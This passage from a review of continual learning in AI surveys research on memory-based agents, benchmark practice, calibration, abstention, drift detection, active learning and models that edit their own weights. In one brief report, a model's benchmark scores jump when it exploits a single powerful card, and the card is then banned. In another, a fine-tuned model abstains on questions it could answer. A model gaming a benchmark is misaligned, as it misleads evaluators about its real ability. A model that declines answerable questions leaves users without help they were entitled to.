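SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, which the researchers take as evidence that it accumulated weak signals. But towards the end of the sequence, only one future year remained, with 50 test reports. A score of 62% means 31 correct answers, and guessing at random would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Cartridges' accuracy stayed between 55% and 58% throughout, which is more convincing because it held over several years.

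In another experiment, an agent worked in a copy of an email program on tasks where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it, and then applying it to a message. On three-step tasks, a playbook written by ACE raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's rate from zero to 40.0%. Both kinds of update helped at every task length, but they used different models and different sources of experience, so we can't tell from these figures which is better.

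### Catastrophic memorizing

The remaining experiment dealt with facts that change. The researchers call it "catastrophic memorizing" when a model fails to update an outdated belief without disrupting the rest of its knowledge. A model could score perfectly on every test of forgetting and still have this problem, because it scores well on those tests by giving the same answers as before.

They compared four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and extracted facts that had changed, such as a city's twin towns. At each of three stages, they gave the methods 500 changed facts or the articles containing them. They then tested the model on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones.

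GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 at the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO was the best of the methods that train the weights. It averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, and its score on unchanged facts did not fall. SDFT learned the changes poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

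Much of that damage came from how the test was built and scored. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so some of the new answers contained no new facts. When the researchers removed such cases and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts. But neither SDFT nor SFT did better than the untrained model on the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

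The cleaner test therefore supports the claim that some methods leave old answers in place, but not the claim that they corrupt other facts in the process. SDFT's result also fits the earlier argument that a method that limits how far a model changes will have trouble replacing its old answers. The version tested here is especially conservative because its teacher is the model from the previous stage, which still gives the old answer. In Shenfeld and colleagues' original version, which taught a model new facts quite successfully, the teacher is given the new information.

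The small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. The 50 test facts are counted separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, methods trained only on those 500 had no training data containing the tested answers, which would help explain why every score is so low. SFT also had to use a learning rate between a third and a tenth of the other methods' because the model collapsed at higher rates.

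### Learning from feedback with frozen weights

The prompt methods in that comparison kept all their lessons in one text. An outside memory can hold many separate lessons and retrieve only the relevant ones. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with agents that handled simulated bank customers. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

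The agents had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and take the right actions for each customer. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times, with a memory that started empty. After each attempt it received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, the feedback was only whether the attempt had succeeded. In the other, the agent also saw the correct actions after a failure. These were the average success rates:

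| What the agent could search | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Documents and its own lessons from success or failure | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Documents and its own lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Documents and the other model's finished lessons | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The agents did much better with lessons about how to apply the policy documents than with retrieval of the documents alone. Mistral's lessons also helped Sonnet, a much stronger model. This transfer is an advantage over weight changes, because a developer generally cannot move an adapter from one company's model to another's.

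It's less clear how far the lessons generalise. The agents attempted every task once before repeating any, so late in the first round they already had dozens of lessons from other customers. Yet Mistral with corrections solved only 9 tasks on its first attempts, compared with 6 for the version without memory, a difference that chance could easily explain. By the fourth attempt it solved 23. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from repeating the same tasks, though the simulated customer's wording varied each time. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules.

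That is still useful to a bank that gets the same requests every day. But the feedback in the experiment was always correct, unlike real customers' feedback, and the researchers ran each version only once. Even after Mistral had learned from corrections and solved a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

### Getting better at a board game

A harder test is whether an agent can develop a skill through practice. In EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, models repeatedly play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and a single playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. There are 21 objectives. Models can carry lessons from one game to the next only through notes they take and the summaries that replace earlier history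 when the context gets too long.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They scored far below an experienced human, who achieved 20 objectives. This was partly due to a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and can play about 15 rounds a day, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day. The models also rarely tried different decks, even though most of their games didn't count towards the score.

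Giving the models an expert's written advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed, step-by-step guide later helped more. The first result suggests that, besides taking poor notes, the models had trouble using good ones to play well.

This has since changed. Epoch now compares a model's best score after ten playthroughs with its best score after only two. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

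Epoch measures human learning differently because it can't erase a person's practice and have them start again. It compares people's last two games with their first two, which may exaggerate their improvement because they knew the early games didn't count. High scores alone are not evidence of learning. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it found how to exploit one powerful card, and Epoch banned the card in September to keep a single trick from dominating the results.

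The weights stay fixed during the ten games, so these gains show that notes and summaries can be enough to learn a fairly complex skill. But the models that learn from practice have different weights from those that couldn't in July, so the ability to write useful notes and act on them seems to come largely from training.

### Does real learning require new weights?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are not enough in most of its settings. Tablan and colleagues argue that memory is enough for a deployed agent to learn continually. Their experiments don't directly contradict each other, because the first paper used a small model and a single prompt that was rewritten at each new stage, while Tablan and colleagues used larger models with a searchable store. The wider disagreement depends on several separate premises.

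An outside store can hold more than a model's weights. At the 2 to 4 bits per weight mentioned earlier, a model with 8 billion weights can hold at most about 4 gigabytes, while a database can keep growing as disks are added. The difficulty is getting the right material into the context. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that giving agents more tools, written skills or specialist helper agents could make them fail at tasks they had previously solved. In the worst case, backward transfer was −34.7%. The weights had not changed, so an agent can lose abilities in practice even when its model is frozen.

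Advocates of weight changes have a better argument about combining knowledge. A search finds only what the agent thinks to look for. If a chemical reaction fails because a supplier changed a solvent, a note about the change is useless unless the agent suspects the solvent. An agent that had learned of the change through its weights could, in principle, make the connection without a search. But training often falls short of this, and context currently works better for isolated facts. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, a model applied invented facts far more reliably when they were in its prompt than after it had learned a series of them through its weights.

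Skills are different. Tablan and colleagues note that the best published models solved only about 40% of the banking tasks even with the necessary documents in the prompt. A larger memory won't help much if a model already has the relevant information and can't use it, though better-written lessons might.

The most efficient place to store knowledge depends on how often the system uses it. In the eight-method study, each training stage took up to an hour on eight high-end chips. Tablan and colleagues add that developers must evaluate the model and check its safety again after every weight update. Writing a note takes almost no compute, but the model has to process it in every conversation that includes it. If 2,000 tokens of notes enter a million conversations, the model processes 2 billion extra tokens. So it makes sense to keep rarely needed or fast-changing facts in memory and to train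 the model on stable knowledge that it uses constantly.

The cost comparison also assumes that a memory update needs less testing, which is doubtful for large changes. Memory raised Sonnet's success rate from about 25% to 40%. A developer who would retest a model after a weight change with an effect that large should have the same reason to retest the agent after adding memory.

Outside memory is easier to inspect than weights, because people can read notes but not weights. But they can't tell from a note when the agent will retrieve it or how the agent will apply it. The notes may also be poorly kept. When Generality Labs audited EBR-bench for Epoch, it found that agents left contradictions uncorrected and often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

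Changes to memory are also easier to undo, though less so when the system derives new lessons from old ones. The Memory Company's product automatically derives general rules from groups of related notes. Deleting a note that turns out to be wrong may leave the general rule in place, so the developer needs a record of which notes each rule came from.

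## Systems that know the limits of what they have learned

Some of a system's knowledge will be wrong or out of date, wherever it is stored. A competence model describes when the system's outputs are reliable. It can be a separate record, such as a table of error rates, or an ability the system acquires in training, such as attaching a probability to each answer.

A competence model should recognise when an answer may be wrong, when an input is unfamiliar, and when the world has changed. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that diagnoses flu may see a patient with a cough and a mild fever, who might have flu or a cold. Even after thousands of similar patients, the model should give an uncertain answer. Another patient may have a disease that never appeared in the training data, a case of what the CRA roadmap calls the "open category" problem.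 Unless the model recognises the case as unfamiliar, it will choose whichever known disease fits best. If the virus then mutates, symptoms that used to mean a cold may now mean flu. Every patient would still look familiar and the model would still be confident, so only comparing many diagnoses with later laboratory results would reveal the change.

### Predict correctly or admit ignorance

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned self-knowledge into a mathematical requirement. Their framework, KWIK, works as follows:

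1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is the true rule.
2. The environment presents an input, which can be as awkward as possible.
3. The learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know".
4. Every prediction must be within a distance ε of the truth. A single bad prediction fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must be at most δ.
5. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the answer, possibly with some noise. The total number of these admissions must stay within a fixed bound.

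Without the bound, a learner could satisfy the other conditions by always outputting "I don't know".

In one of their examples, a bar's regulars include an instigator and a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The owner doesn't know who the two are but wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With five regulars, there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

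The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the outcomes so far. If they all make the same prediction, it gives that prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the outcome, and removes the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, and the learner can always make a prediction when only one is left, so a learner that starts with 20 hypotheses gives this output at most 19 times. A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group could need to give it 32 times, once for every possible group.

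Suppose the regulars are Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eva:

| Group in the bar | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Learner's output | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 of 20 | No fight | No fight | 20 |
| Ann and Ben | 6 of 20 | I don't know | Fight | 6 |
| Ann | 3 of 6 | I don't know | No fight | 3 |
| Ben and Cara | 2 of 3 | I don't know | No fight | 1 |

After three admissions, the learner has worked out that Ben is the instigator and Cara the peacemaker.

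The same approach can work with infinitely many hypotheses. In the two-weight model from earlier, suppose the learner has seen only one example, in which the input (1, 1) gives 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits this example and gives 2 for the input (2, 2), so a KWIK learner can safely answer 2. These pairs give different outputs for (1, 0), so the learner outputs "I don't know". The network trained by gradient steps outputs 0.5 for (1, 0), with no sign that this is a guess. For a weighted sum of d inputs without noise, a KWIK learner needs to output "I don't know" at most d times, or twice in this case.

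Li and colleagues developed the framework for agents that explore. In another of their examples, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network. It estimates the best route's cost at 14, when the true cost is 12, so it keeps taking a route that costs 13. An agent that could recognize its estimate as a guess would have a reason to try the other route.

A learner that avoids all mistakes can end up saying "I don't know" very often. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if certain conditions hold, and the learner has to find out which of 40 conditions matter. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^20 times, or about a million.

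### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The guarantee assumes that the true rule is among the hypotheses and doesn't change. Suppose Dev also starts fights. The four evenings in the table would have gone the same way, so the learner would still conclude that Ben is the only instigator. When Dev and Eva come in together, it would confidently predict a quiet evening and be wrong. Under the KWIK rules it sees outcomes only after an admission, so it would never discover the mistake. When the true rule is outside the set, the learner still makes at most 19 admissions, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

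A deployed system usually can't assume that the true rule is among the hypotheses it considers. Nobody can list every rule that might govern next winter's flu or a software library's next release, and even if the hypotheses included the true rule in January, that rule may have changed by June. Ordinary training also finds one setting of the weights that fits the data and keeps no record of others that would have fitted equally well, so the system can't check whether their predictions disagree.

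A learner that kept seeing outcomes after confident predictions would do better. The fight between Dev and Eva would then rule out its last hypothesis and show that its assumptions were wrong.

### Ignorance and chance

One unexpected outcome is decisive in the bar because the rule there has no randomness. Most real data do. Li and colleagues' simplest example with noise is a biased coin, where the learner has to estimate the probability of heads. The number of tosses it needs to see is:

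tosses = (1 / (2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

A system estimating the probability that a coin lands heads needs 738 tosses to be 95% sure of getting within 0.05 of the true value. Halving the permitted error would quadruple the number of tosses needed. But however many tosses the system sees, it can never predict the next one with certainty.

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. A single probability doesn't show which kind is present. A learner might output 50% both for a coin it has seen tossed 738 times and for one it has never seen tossed, although only the second coin gives it a reason to collect more data.

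### Detecting data shift

Randomness also makes it harder to notice that the world has changed, because a run of errors may be bad luck. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, looks for a rise in the error rate that is too large to put down to chance:

1. After each case i whose correct answer is known, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p) / i).
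2. Record the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, give a warning and start storing new cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, declare a drift. Train a new model on the cases stored since the warning and restart the count.

Suppose a flu model has been wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 cases, and p + s is at its lowest. Then s is about 0.0095, so the warning threshold is 0.119 and the drift threshold is 0.128. If the virus mutates and the error rate jumps to 30%, the detector will typically give a warning after about 50 more cases and declare a drift after about 105. After 10,000 cases at 10%, it would need just over 300 more to declare a drift, because the new errors are averaged with many more old results. ADWIN, another well-known detector, reduces this problem by dropping old data when recent results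 differ too much from earlier ones.

Both detectors need a record of which predictions were wrong. A hospital might get laboratory results within days, but a chatbot's developer may never find out whether most of its answers were right. Monitoring the inputs instead requires no correct answers and can reveal unfamiliar cases, but it would miss a mutation that changes what familiar symptoms mean.

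### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) |

The model is overconfident by 10 points in the first row and perfectly calibrated in the second. Weighting each row's gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 5 points.

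A model that gave 70% confidence to all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since 70 are correct, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table scores 0.62, and the model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, the same as chance.

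Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If users start asking harder questions, the same confidence scores may become too high even though the model hasn't changed.

### What language models know about their own knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities larger language models gave their answers were reasonably well calibrated when questions listed answer options in the right format. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning could teach a model to predict whether it knew an answer.

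Predicting success on practical tasks turned out to be harder. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. All were overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

In a second experiment, the models chose whether to accept contracts for such tasks, earning a simulated dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. They received nine offers in a row, could see how their earlier contracts had turned out, and could solve about half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances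 of success, but those estimates stayed too high. On longer software tasks, several Claude models became more overconfident as they worked.

Tests of abstention measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two models fine-tuned to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traced poor abstention in small models to this kind of fine-tuning.

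One of the datasets included questions whose answers had changed since the models' training data ended. More accurate models tended to abstain less on these questions. A frozen model cannot detect that a particular fact has changed, but it could identify questions that might have a new answer, such as who currently holds an office.

The leading models have since become much better at admitting ignorance. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, the hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance when it fails to answer correctly. In June, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quoted rates for five models, from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 86%. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for Google's newest model on version 1.1 of the benchmark, the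 lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The change of version makes the comparison inexact, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The 45% condition matters because a model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that was fine-tuned to abstain. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it should have answered. On those it attempted, it was about as accurate as before (52.2%, up from 50.3%), so the training had mostly made it more cautious. Part of the problem was that the model had learned to abstain whenever the documents it was given lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge.

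Training can improve discrimination too. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. This increase probably overstates the effect of training, because the paper used the untrained models' stated confidence but read the trained models' confidence from their internal signals.

A model's confidence can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with how famous the subject of a question was (0.31) than with whether the model knew the fact (0.21). For a Claude model, the two correlations were almost equal (0.38 and 0.39). Fame is a useful clue because models know more about famous things, but a subject's fame doesn't change when an update teaches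 the model an obscure fact.

Models' descriptions of their own behaviour have a similar weakness. In one test in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models described themselves more accurately after training to predict their own behaviour. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted theirs better after the training, so part of the improvement came from the trained models becoming more typical.

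### When the system changes faster than its picture of itself

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's self-knowledge stays accurate after an update. They fine-tuned seven open models on factual questions and asked each model, before and after, whether it could answer a question correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven, but self-judgement got worse in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the AUROC for self-judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance. Some models then underestimated what they knew, while others overestimated it.

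In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | AUROC of self-judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.519 |
| After gentler fine-tuning | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| The same, with retrained self-judgement | 69.9% | 0.770 |

Ordinary fine-tuning damaged both the model's knowledge and its self-judgement. The gentler method, which corrected only the wrong part of the model's own answers, preserved its knowledge but still damaged its self-judgement. To repair self-judgement, Fu and colleagues trained a separate adapter on several intermediate versions of the model, so the right response to "Can you answer this question correctly?" could change from one version to the next.

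The repair has to be repeated as the model is updated. Over three successive updates, the AUROC of an adapter trained only during the first fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754, while that of an adapter retrained each time stayed at about 0.80. The decline is slow, but three updates are few for a system that keeps learning. At its fastest, Cursor can release three versions of Composer in a day.

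One possible explanation is that models store facts and judge their own knowledge in different places. Fu and colleagues found that the self-judgement signal was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research located facts about a third of the way through. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes evidence that one mechanism detects whether a model knows about a person or thing, while others retrieve the information. An update could therefore change the stored facts without changing the model's judgement of what it knows.

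An overall score may not show that a competence model is out of date. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, compared versions of open models saved at different points in their initial training. Confidence scores copied from an earlier version to later ones still had an AUROC above 0.8, because most questions that are easy for one version are also easy for the next. They then looked only at questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. On these questions, the copied scores must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since each question has the same confidence whether the answer is right or wrong.

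Recalculating confidence from the current model's own probabilities worked better. For a model called Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, this method scored 0.886, nearly matching the 0.890 of a confidence estimator trained on the model's later versions. On the questions where knowledge had changed, it scored 0.760, compared with 0.825 for the trained estimator. Developers checking whether a competence model is still accurate after an update should therefore test it separately on what the update changed.

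*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) also offers evidence that a model's self-knowledge can follow an update without new training labels. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and trained it to explain the hint's effect by predicting how its answer would change without it. The training labels described the original model's behaviour, which shifted somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. In two other tasks, on moral judgements and refusals, the figures were 82% and 63%. The explanations also kept up with further changes in behaviour when the researchers mixed in other training data.

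This worked only when a penalty kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also trained the explanations alongside the other changes, whereas Fu and colleagues' frozen adapter was tested on updates made after it was trained. Self-knowledge may therefore stay accurate through modest changes if a developer trains it at the same time, but each of Guo and colleagues' models learned to explain only one narrow kind of behaviour.

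A developer can also put the competence model outside the system. *MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models from eight laboratories and found that they had some knowledge of their strengths but did not update it from feedback or act on it appropriately. External constraints on what the models could do reduced the rate of confident failures from 0.600 to 0.143.

An outside judge stays the same when the system is updated, which is an advantage but also means it can become outdated. Wang and colleagues tested one built on Qwen3-8B. It judged Olmo 3 7B as well as an estimator trained on the later versions did, but was much worse than that estimator on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, partly because it was less likely to answer correctly itself. A system that keeps learning may eventually learn too much for a fixed judge to assess.

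## Systems that choose their own training data and edits

A system that can estimate what it doesn't know can use that estimate to choose what to learn next. Of the four update decisions, the choice of data is the easiest to hand over to the system, and researchers have studied how to do this for decades. Some recent systems also write their own training text and choose their training settings, and one has edited its own weights directly.

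### Active learning

In active learning, a system picks the examples that people then label. This saves work when raw examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. The usual cycle has three steps:

1. Train a model on a few labelled examples.
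2. Run it on a large pool of unlabelled examples and pick the one it is least certain about.
3. Have a person label that example, add it to the training data, and train again.

There are several ways to measure uncertainty. The lecture slides *Active Learning* (2014) include the "least confident" rule, which picks the example x with the largest value of:

1 − P(most likely label | x)

The "smallest margin" rule instead picks the example with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. Suppose a model gives Ann a probability of 0.50 for flu, 0.45 for a cold and 0.05 for an allergy, and gives Ben 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The least confident rule picks Ben, because his highest probability is 0.45 and Ann's is 0.50, while the smallest margin rule picks Ann, because her gap is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.15. Neither rule separates uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty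 due to chance, so some of the labels may improve the model little.

The savings can still be large. Settles reports that, in sorting baseball messages from hockey messages, 30 labels chosen by uncertainty gave 81% accuracy, while 30 random ones gave 73%. A laboratory robot that chose its own yeast experiments spent a hundredth as much on materials as it would have by choosing them at random.

The drawback is that the labelled examples no longer represent the whole population. Suppose a system uses a single cut-off on a test score to tell colds from flu, and its patients fall into four groups:

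| Test score | Share of patients | True diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 45% | Cold |
| 20 to 30 | 5% | Flu |
| 45 to 55 | 5% | Cold below 50, flu above |
| 90 to 100 | 45% | Flu |

The first few labels will probably come from the two large groups, so the system puts its cut-off halfway between them, at 50. It then requests labels for the patients closest to 50, and these all agree with the cut-off. In a large pool there is always another patient close to 50, so the system never requests a label for anyone scoring 20 to 30. It misdiagnoses that whole group, which is 5% of patients. A cut-off of 15 would misdiagnose only 2.5%, but the system will not move its cut-off there, however many more labels it requests.

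One remedy is to give every patient some chance of selection and weight each label by the inverse of that chance, so a selected patient who had a 10% chance counts ten times. This removes the bias in the long run, though a few heavily weighted patients can make the results erratic.

The bias can also help. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) cites several cases in which a model trained on a chosen subset made fewer errors than one trained on all the data. Ordinary training minimises a smooth stand-in for the number of errors, and the paper shows that choosing uncertain examples brings training closer to minimising the number itself. But training this way can settle on a solution, such as the cut-off of 50, that is better only than its close neighbours.

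Some early systems invented their own examples instead of picking them from a pool. In 1992, Lang and Baum had a network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many were hybrids that nobody could recognise.

### SEAL

Language models can write coherent training examples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes a "self-edit" and then trains on it. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In SEAL, it contains only training data and settings such as the learning rate.

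SEAL consists of two loops, one inside the other. When the task is to learn facts, the inner loop updates the model:

1. Give the model a passage and ask it to list the passage's implications. This list is the self-edit.
2. Fine-tune an adapter on the passage and the list.
3. Ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits:

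1. Run the inner loop on five different self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. For each passage, keep the self-edit that led to the best answers.
3. Fine-tune the model to write self-edits like those.

This is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each self-edit earns a reward of 1 or 0. Those that earn 0 are dropped, so the method amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the successful ones. A self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help the next, so the researchers generated and scored new ones in each round. They also ran each inner loop three times to reduce noise. With these repeats, one round required 750 small training runs, which took about six hours on two high-end chips.

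After two rounds, they tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. It learned the passages either one at a time, starting afresh for each, or all together:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
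| Passage and the model's implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a model needs varied examples of a fact before it can use that fact. The outer loop added 7.3 points when the model learned one passage at a time, but only 2.8 when it learned 200 together. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's text in the first column is only about seven questions. Still, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write training text for itself that was about as useful as a much larger model's.

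Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model, which had 1 billion weights, made each self-edit by choosing from a set of options. It could create extra examples by, for example, rotating or flipping the grids, and it set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The outer loop raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%.

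That result is weaker than it looks because it covers only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with suitable training settings. With five self-edits per puzzle, successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. One set of settings designed by people solved all eight puzzles, so SEAL learned to find good settings but not better ones than people had already found.

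Most of these tests involved one update from the same starting point. The researchers also updated a model on a series of passages, with a new self-edit for each, and retested it on the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The outer loop did not prevent this because its reward counted only questions about the current passage, so self-edits that damaged older knowledge went unpenalized. Zweiger and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty when the model can no longer answer earlier questions correctly, or combining SEAL with one of the methods for protecting old weights.

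SEAL also needs someone to supply questions and correct answers for every passage in the outer loop. The researchers propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let SEAL train on any text, but if the model misread a passage, the same mistake could appear in both the training text and the test.

### A model that edits its own weights

In SEAL, the model writes text and an ordinary training program turns the text into new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training program and had the model write the new values itself. They used Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and gave it access to those weights. In earlier work by Takehi and colleagues, a much stronger model had edited a small one.

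Each session began with the model's graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could then write Python code to read and overwrite weights, and request up to 20 runs of itself to test an edit or record the network's internal signals. The software blocked gradients and training of any kind.

The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish. In one session, 80.5% of its practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were correct. The model compared its internal signals on 20 answers that finished with those on 20 that didn't, and calculated the direction u in which they differed. It then changed two tables of weights in the eighth layer:

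new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

This shrinks the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

### The paired test

To find out whether an edit helps, the software has the edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem i, di is the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. With m problems:

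average change = (1/m) × Σ di

standard error = √( Σ (di − average change)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose the model answers four problems twice each, and the differences are 0.5, 0, 1 and −0.5. The average change of 0.25 is large, but it could easily be due to chance, because the squared deviations add up to 1.25 and the standard error is therefore √(1.25 / 12) = 0.32. Pairing the answers prevents an edit from looking good merely because it was tested on easier problems. Averaging within each problem first matters too, because eight answers to one problem provide less information than one answer to each of eight problems.

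The model could run this test on practice problems as often as its 20 runs allowed. In a second set of sessions, Fan and colleagues added a check on problems that the model could neither read nor use. The software tested the final edit on them once, showed the model the result, and let it submit or withdraw the edit. These were the first eight sessions, with changes in percentage points:

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Change on 490 new problems (95% interval) |
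|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | One direction reversed and amplified in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3 | None | | Withdrew | |
| 4 | None | | Withdrew | |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew | |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | |
| 7 | None | | Withdrew | |
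| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

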